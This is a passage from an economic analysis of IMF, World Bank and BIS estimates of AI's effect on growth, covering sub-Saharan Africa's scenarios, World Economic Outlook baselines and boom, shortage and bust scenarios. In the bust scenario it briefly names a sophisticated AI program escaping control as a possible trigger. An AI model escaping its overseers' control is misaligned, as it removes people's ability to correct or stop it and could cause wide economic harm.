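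### Sub-Saharan Africa: 0.4 to 4 percent over ten years

Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Potential*, estimated that AI could raise output in sub-Saharan Africa by about 4 percent over ten years, or nearly half a percentage point a year. That gain would require much better electricity, internet access and skills. Under current conditions, the estimated gain is only 0.4 percent.

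They used a version of Acemoglu's formula that adds up the gains from each sector i:

TFP gain = Σᵢ λᵢ × exposureᵢ × adoption rateᵢ × productivity gainᵢ

Output gain ≈ TFP gain / (1 − capital's share of income)

The weight λᵢ is the sector's total sales divided by GDP. The second line is the textbook rule for the effect of added investment.

Under current conditions, TFP rises by 0.2 percent, compared with about 1 percent in Europe. Only about 22 percent of African jobs are highly exposed, fewer than 10 percent of people use AI, and the assumed savings in farming are a third of those in other sectors. South Africa does best, with a TFP gain of about 0.4 percent. (Inter Press Service's *Africa Can Grow Faster With AI* (2026), an article by IMF staff, gives 0.2 percent as the gain in GDP, but in the paper this is the gain in productivity.)

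The first obstacle is unreliable electricity. About half of the region's people lack a reliable supply, and 78 percent of firms report regular outages, with average losses of 8.4 percent of annual sales. Only 38 percent of Africans used the internet in 2024, compared with 68 percent of people worldwide. Mobile networks reach 86 percent of the population, so for many the obstacle is the cost of data and devices.

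Sub-Saharan Africa has less than 1 percent of the world's data-centre capacity, and nearly half of its data centres are in South Africa, Nigeria and Kenya. Building more would strain the grid, since hosting 0.5 percent of the world's AI capacity by 2035 would require about a tenth of the region's 2023 generating capacity. But some uses need little of this infrastructure, such as advice sent by text message to farmers with basic phones.

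Skills and computing power are also scarce. Enrolment in higher education is about 9 percent, compared with 40 percent worldwide, and only 5 percent of Africa's AI specialists have reliable access to the computing power they need for research. Cheaper access to AI may not be enough where education is weak. Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, recommend that countries below a threshold of human capital also reduce the cost of learning to use AI and applying it.

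The high-adoption scenario assumes that countries overcome these obstacles. Its 4 percent gain has five parts:

| Source of the gain | Contribution after ten years (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Productivity under current conditions | 0.2 |
| AI use in more kinds of non-farm work | 0.3 |
| Faster adoption | 0.8 |
| Higher productivity in farming | 0.8 |
| Additional capital | 1.9 |
| Total gain in output | 4.0 |

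Schindler and colleagues assume higher adoption and exposure, then describe the reforms that would make the increase possible. They do not calculate each reform's contribution or subtract its cost.

Some evidence supports the farming gain. In one cited study, farmers who received AI advice by text message had crop yields 16.6 percent higher than a matched comparison group, though the study covered only one season. In randomised trials in five African countries, digital advice raised yields by up to 15 percent, but such advice does not always involve AI.

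The additional capital, almost half of the total, is less certain. The formula adds it automatically, but African firms may struggle to raise the money. Venture capital funding for the continent fell to about $2.2 billion in 2024, and 84 percent of it went to four countries. If Che and colleagues are right that late adopters face rising capital costs, investment will be hardest to finance when Africa needs it.

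The 4 percent estimate also leaves out AI's effects on prices and on the movement of workers and capital between sectors. Schindler and colleagues cite a separate estimate of about −0.1 percentage points a year for these effects. They call this limited, but over ten years it would remove about 1 percentage point, a quarter of the gain.

### Whether the African estimate conflicts with the global model

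For low-income countries, the global model gives an output gain of 0.9 to 2.7 percent over ten years. The African range of 0.4 to 4 percent is wider at both ends, mainly because its assumptions differ. The 0.4 percent estimate assumes today's adoption rates and uses Acemoglu's cautious inputs. The global model assumes larger productivity gains and includes trade with countries that AI has made richer.

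The 4 percent estimate assumes reforms that are absent from the global model's 2.7 percent estimate. It also assumes that AI will substantially improve farming, which is barely affected according to the exposure index. Without the farming gain, TFP would rise by 1.3 percent and output by about 2.5 percent, close to the global model's figure. The two estimates also cover different groups of countries, since South Africa, one of the region's largest economies, is not a low-income country.

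The two papers differ on whether poor countries can catch up. Cerutti and colleagues expect the gap in gains to persist even if preparedness and access improve. But in the African high-adoption scenario, TFP rises by 2.1 percent, which is more than the estimated gain for Europe. Schindler and colleagues calculate that nearly doubling adoption in Europe, to about 40 percent, would raise its gain only from about 1 percent to 1.2 percent.

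That comparison probably understates Europe's gain. The formula multiplies exposure by adoption, so nearly doubling adoption should nearly double the gain, to almost 2 percent, unless the original estimate of 1 percent already includes some of that increase in adoption. Africa's gain would then roughly match Europe's, but only if AI helps farmers as much as Schindler and colleagues assume.

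## AI in the World Economic Outlook's forecasts and scenarios

The estimates for Europe, Asia and Africa describe productivity gains that build up over years. The WEO mainly forecasts growth for this year and next, and over so short a period AI affects output mostly through companies' heavy spending on data centres and chips. This spending raises demand for construction, chips and power, whether or not the data centres ever make anyone more productive. Productivity gains raise supply, the amount an economy can produce with its existing workers and machines. The IMF's baseline includes the extra demand but no extra boost to supply.

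Demand and supply also differ in how long they can add to growth. Suppose a country's spending on data centres rises from 1 to 2 percent of output in a year. If domestic firms supply everything and nothing else changes, growth that year is about 1 percentage point higher. If spending then stays at 2 percent, output remains high, but the spending adds almost nothing to growth the following year. A return to 1 percent would lower growth by about a percentage point. AI can therefore keep adding to growth after the building boom only if it raises productivity.

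Much of the equipment comes from abroad. When an American company buys Korean memory chips, US investment and US imports rise by the same amount, so the purchase adds to Korea's output and not to America's. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (July 2026) shows how large this effect has become. Korea's economy grew at an annual rate of 7.5 percent in the first quarter of 2026, against a forecast of 1.8 percent, mostly because of exports of semiconductors and AI hardware. The US economy grew by 2.1 percent, less than the 2.5 percent forecast. American firms invested heavily in equipment and intellectual property, but imports surged and consumers spent less freely.

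### What the baseline includes

For the July baseline, IMF staff assumed that the AI-driven technology cycle would moderate and that there would be "no exogenous boost to productivity growth". This means they did not add a boost by assumption, whereas Cerutti and colleagues did add one in the global model. The forecast does allow for productivity gains already under way, since staff cite "productivity strength" as one reason they expect the US economy to grow by 2.3 percent in 2026. Some of that strength may come from AI, but the forecast does not separate AI's contribution from that of other causes.

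The October baseline appears to treat AI in the same way. Kurtenbach (2026) reports in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* that it too assumes the boom in AI demand will moderate. The growth forecast for 2026 rose from 3.0 to 3.1 percent, and Lawder (2026), in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, attributes the increase largely to continued investment in AI infrastructure. Neither account mentions an added productivity gain.

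| Forecast published in 2026 | World growth in 2026 (%) | World growth in 2027 (%) | Treatment of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3.3 | 3.2 | Strong technology investment supports growth |
| April | 3.1 | 3.2 | Lower expectations of AI productivity are a downside risk |
| July | 3.0 | 3.4 | Demand moderates; no added productivity boost |
| October | 3.1 | 3.4 | Demand moderates; separate scenarios for a boom and a bust |

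AI explains only part of the movement in these figures. War in the Middle East closed the Strait of Hormuz, a major oil route, and lowered the forecasts for 2026. The figure for 2027 is higher in large part because Gulf oil producers are expected to recover. In July, staff raised their 2027 forecast for the Middle East and Central Asia by 1.9 points, to 6.5 percent.

Growth has also become more concentrated. In the October report, 32 economies account for 95 percent of world growth, down from 54 in April (Xinhua, *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct*, 2026). Kurtenbach notes that the United States and China generate more than three-quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment. Countries that supply this equipment do well even if they import their energy. Many low-income countries import energy and sell no AI hardware, so they pay higher fuel bills without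 gaining from AI demand.

Malaysia and Thailand are among the main beneficiaries of hardware demand, but their region, emerging Asia, has one of the smaller productivity gains in the global model. Like Vietnam's electronics exports, their present growth reflects how much others are spending on AI.

### The range of 0.1 to 0.8 points

The IMF has used a range of 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year for the extra world growth from the supply effect over the medium term, which in the WEO usually means about five years. The upper end comes from the April 2024 WEO, which examined ways to reverse a long slowdown in growth and gave 0.8 points as a possible maximum, depending on how widely firms adopted AI and how it affected workers. In the January 2026 update, which gives the full range, the result depends on how quickly AI is adopted and how much countries improve their readiness for it.

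At the low end of the range, 0.1 percentage points a year, output would rise by 0.5 percent over five years and 1 percent over ten. At the high end, 0.8 points a year, it would rise by about 4 percent over five years and 8 percent over ten. The global model's high scenario, with a gain of nearly 4 percent after ten years, works out to about 0.4 points a year, in the middle of the range.

Georgieva's figure of half a point a year is also near the middle. She gives no source for it, although she links to IMF research for other claims in the same article, including the 40 percent estimate. The closest precedent is IMF research from April 2025 on AI's electricity needs, which estimated a gain of about 0.5 percent of world output a year between 2025 and 2030. Georgieva applies a similar rate to the whole next decade, which doubles the total gain from about 2.5 to 5 percent.

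The global model's high scenario gives some support for a boost of half a point a year over the first five years, but not over ten. World output is 2.4 percent higher after five years, or nearly half a point a year. It gains only about another 1.5 points over the next five, or about 0.3 a year, because most of the assumed productivity gain has already arrived. Half a point a year for a full decade would therefore require a larger or longer-lasting productivity gain than even the optimistic case in the IMF's main published model. That is possible, and Georgieva says only that the boost "could be" this large, but the WEO baseline does not include it.

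### The January 2026 scenarios

In January 2026, the IMF forecast world growth of 3.3 percent for the year, 0.2 percentage points more than it had forecast in October 2025. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk* attributes the forecast to stronger investment in technology and AI. The IMF's *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (2026) estimates that world output would be 0.3 percent higher in 2026 than in the baseline forecast if AI began to deliver its promised productivity gains, and that growth would be 0.4 points lower if AI shares fell moderately and borrowing became harder.

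The correction scenario comes from the October 2025 WEO. A fall in share prices reduces spending because shareholders feel poorer, and tighter credit makes it harder for firms to invest. The effect on shareholders' spending could be much stronger than in the dot-com crash. US shares were worth 132 percent of US output in 2001 and 226 percent by January 2026. A 20 percent fall would therefore wipe out wealth equal to about 45 percent of a year's output, compared with 26 percent in 2001.

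By the IMF's estimates, a moderate fall in AI shares could reduce world growth slightly more than the wartime closure of the Strait of Hormuz, one of the world's most important shipping routes. According to Xinhua, the IMF estimated that the closure would have cut world growth in 2026 by 0.9 percentage points if nobody had adapted. Rerouted oil, stored fuel and extra production elsewhere reduced the loss to about 0.3 points.

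In October 2025, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, thought an AI bust was possible but unlikely to cause a systemic crisis because he did not see "enormous links from the debt channel" (BusinessWorld, *AI investment boom may lead to bust, but not likely systemic crisis*). Shareholders bear most of the loss when a company funds a failed investment from its own cash, but if the company borrowed the money, the loss can spread to banks, insurers and bond funds.

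That reassurance has since weakened. Georgieva reports that hyperscalers, the large technology companies that run data centres, increased their share of investment-grade bond issuance from less than 1 percent to 10 percent in two years. She also describes circular deals in which hyperscalers invest in AI developers that then buy computing capacity from them. If a developer earns less revenue than expected, the hyperscaler can lose money on its investment and also lose sales.

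### The October 2026 scenarios

The October report examines risks to its forecast in a separate box. 凤凰网's *全球豪赌AI，国际货币基金组织推演三种结局* (2026), a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, describes three AI scenarios: a productivity boom, a boom that runs into shortages, and a bust. The IMF does not say which is most likely.

In the productivity boom scenario, firms adopt AI widely and become more productive. Growth is strong, but inflation stays under control because supply rises along with demand. This is the only one of the three scenarios in which productivity gains arrive soon enough to replace the building boom as a source of growth. Countries that are ready to use AI would presumably gain most, as in the global model.

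The second scenario also assumes that AI works as promised, but chipmakers and other suppliers cannot keep up with orders. Companies bid up the price of scarce equipment, inflation and interest rates rise, and growth slows for a time before the productivity gains arrive. Chip producers could earn more per chip during the shortage, while indebted governments and firms everywhere would pay more to borrow. The AI boom could therefore raise borrowing costs in poor countries years before they have much AI of their own.

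In July, IMF staff noted that strong AI-driven activity was already pushing prices up, and advised that central banks might have to do more where it threatened to overheat the economy. Electricity could also become a bottleneck. Georgieva cites International Energy Agency projections that data centres will use 3 percent of the world's electricity by 2030, more than Japan uses today.

In the bust scenario, AI falls short of expectations, or AI companies earn much less than investors hoped. A sophisticated AI program escaping control or a devastating AI-enabled cyberattack could also destroy confidence. US investment falls, Asian exports suffer, share prices collapse and the dollar weakens. World growth in 2028 is as much as 1.3 percentage points lower than it would be without the bust. If growth would otherwise be close to the 3.4 percent forecast for 2027, a reduction of that size would leave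 it at about 2.1 percent.

This loss is more than three times the one in the January scenario and would cancel over two and a half years of the gains Georgieva describes. Rich and poor countries would both lose, but the hardware exporters that gained most from the boom are especially vulnerable, because American customers would order less and a weaker dollar would make Asian goods more expensive for them. Korea has much to lose, since its exports in September 2026 were more than 80 percent higher than a year earlier, according to 凤凰网.

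The amount of planned investment makes a large loss plausible. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the United States will spend over $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032, an average of about 3.6 percent of GDP a year. If companies halved spending of that size within a year, they would remove demand equal to 1.8 percent of US output, though part of the loss would fall on foreign suppliers. Lower share prices and tighter credit would add to the loss.

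### Whether AI of ordinary ability is the right assumption

Even at the top of the IMF's range, AI would be a useful but fairly ordinary technology. Adding 0.8 percentage points to growth of 3.4 percent gives 4.2 percent, and the world economy grew faster than that in the mid-2000s. Critics can reasonably object that the IMF excludes by assumption artificial general intelligence, which many AI developers are aiming for and which could do most of the mental work that people do.

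The task formula shows how much depends on this assumption. If, hypothetically, AI took over 60 percent of tasks within ten years and halved their cost, the formula would give a TFP gain of 30 percent, or about 2.7 points a year, many times any of the IMF's estimates for the world. The formula is reliable only for small changes, but it does not itself limit the gain to a few percent.

Even very capable AI can raise output only so far if an economy needs every task in fixed proportions. If AI does 60 percent of the work at no cost, people and machines still have to do the other 40 percent. Output could rise to two and a half times its former level as workers moved into those tasks, but no further until AI could do some of them too. Faster research, which the global model leaves out, might raise this limit.

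IMF staff have begun to examine a wider set of possibilities. Barhoumi et al. (2026), in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, draw lessons from a scenario-planning exercise, in which participants think through several different futures instead of agreeing on the most likely one. The method suits this subject because informed people disagree about what AI will be able to do. The results can guide preparation, but they cannot provide a better estimate than the range of 0.1 to 0.8 points.

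The objection matters much less for the baseline than for the ten-year figures. A more capable AI released tomorrow would still need data centres, electricity and firms willing to reorganise, so it might not change world growth much by the end of 2027. Those obstacles are easier to overcome over a decade. The IMF's long-run figures are best treated as estimates for AI that helps with a limited share of work, not as an upper limit on what AI could do.

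### Whether the gains will come late

The opposite objection is that even 0.5 points a year may be too high. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) reports that the evidence from individual tasks is mixed and that economies without the necessary infrastructure and institutions risk falling behind. Models trained mainly on English-language data from rich countries may need considerable adaptation elsewhere. The BIS's *AI and the global economy* also describes the productivity gains as uncertain and uneven, but finds that the investment boom is already large enough to affect the global outlook.

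A delay would reduce the yearly effect without reducing the eventual gain. If AI raised world output by 5 percent over twenty years instead of ten, it would add only about a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth, which might not show clearly in statistics. The World Bank expects a long slowdown in potential growth, the rate an economy can sustain, to continue. If growth from other sources fell by a quarter of a point over the same period, AI would offset the decline and world growth would appear unchanged.

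Households would still benefit from gains that came ten years late, but investors who have borrowed to build data centres cannot wait that long. Georgieva made this point in Bangkok, according to 凤凰网. She said that people tend to overestimate a new technology's benefits in the short run and underestimate them in the long run, that expectations were too high, and that some turbulence was unavoidable even if the gains eventually arrived. She worried that investors would withdraw in disappointment when AI failed to raise productivity at once.

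A bust could happen even if AI served its users well. If competition among developers pushed prices down, customers could get most of the benefit while AI companies earned too little to justify their share prices. Something similar happened with the internet. Technology shares crashed in 2000, but information technology is estimated to have boosted American productivity growth over the period from 1995 to 2006.
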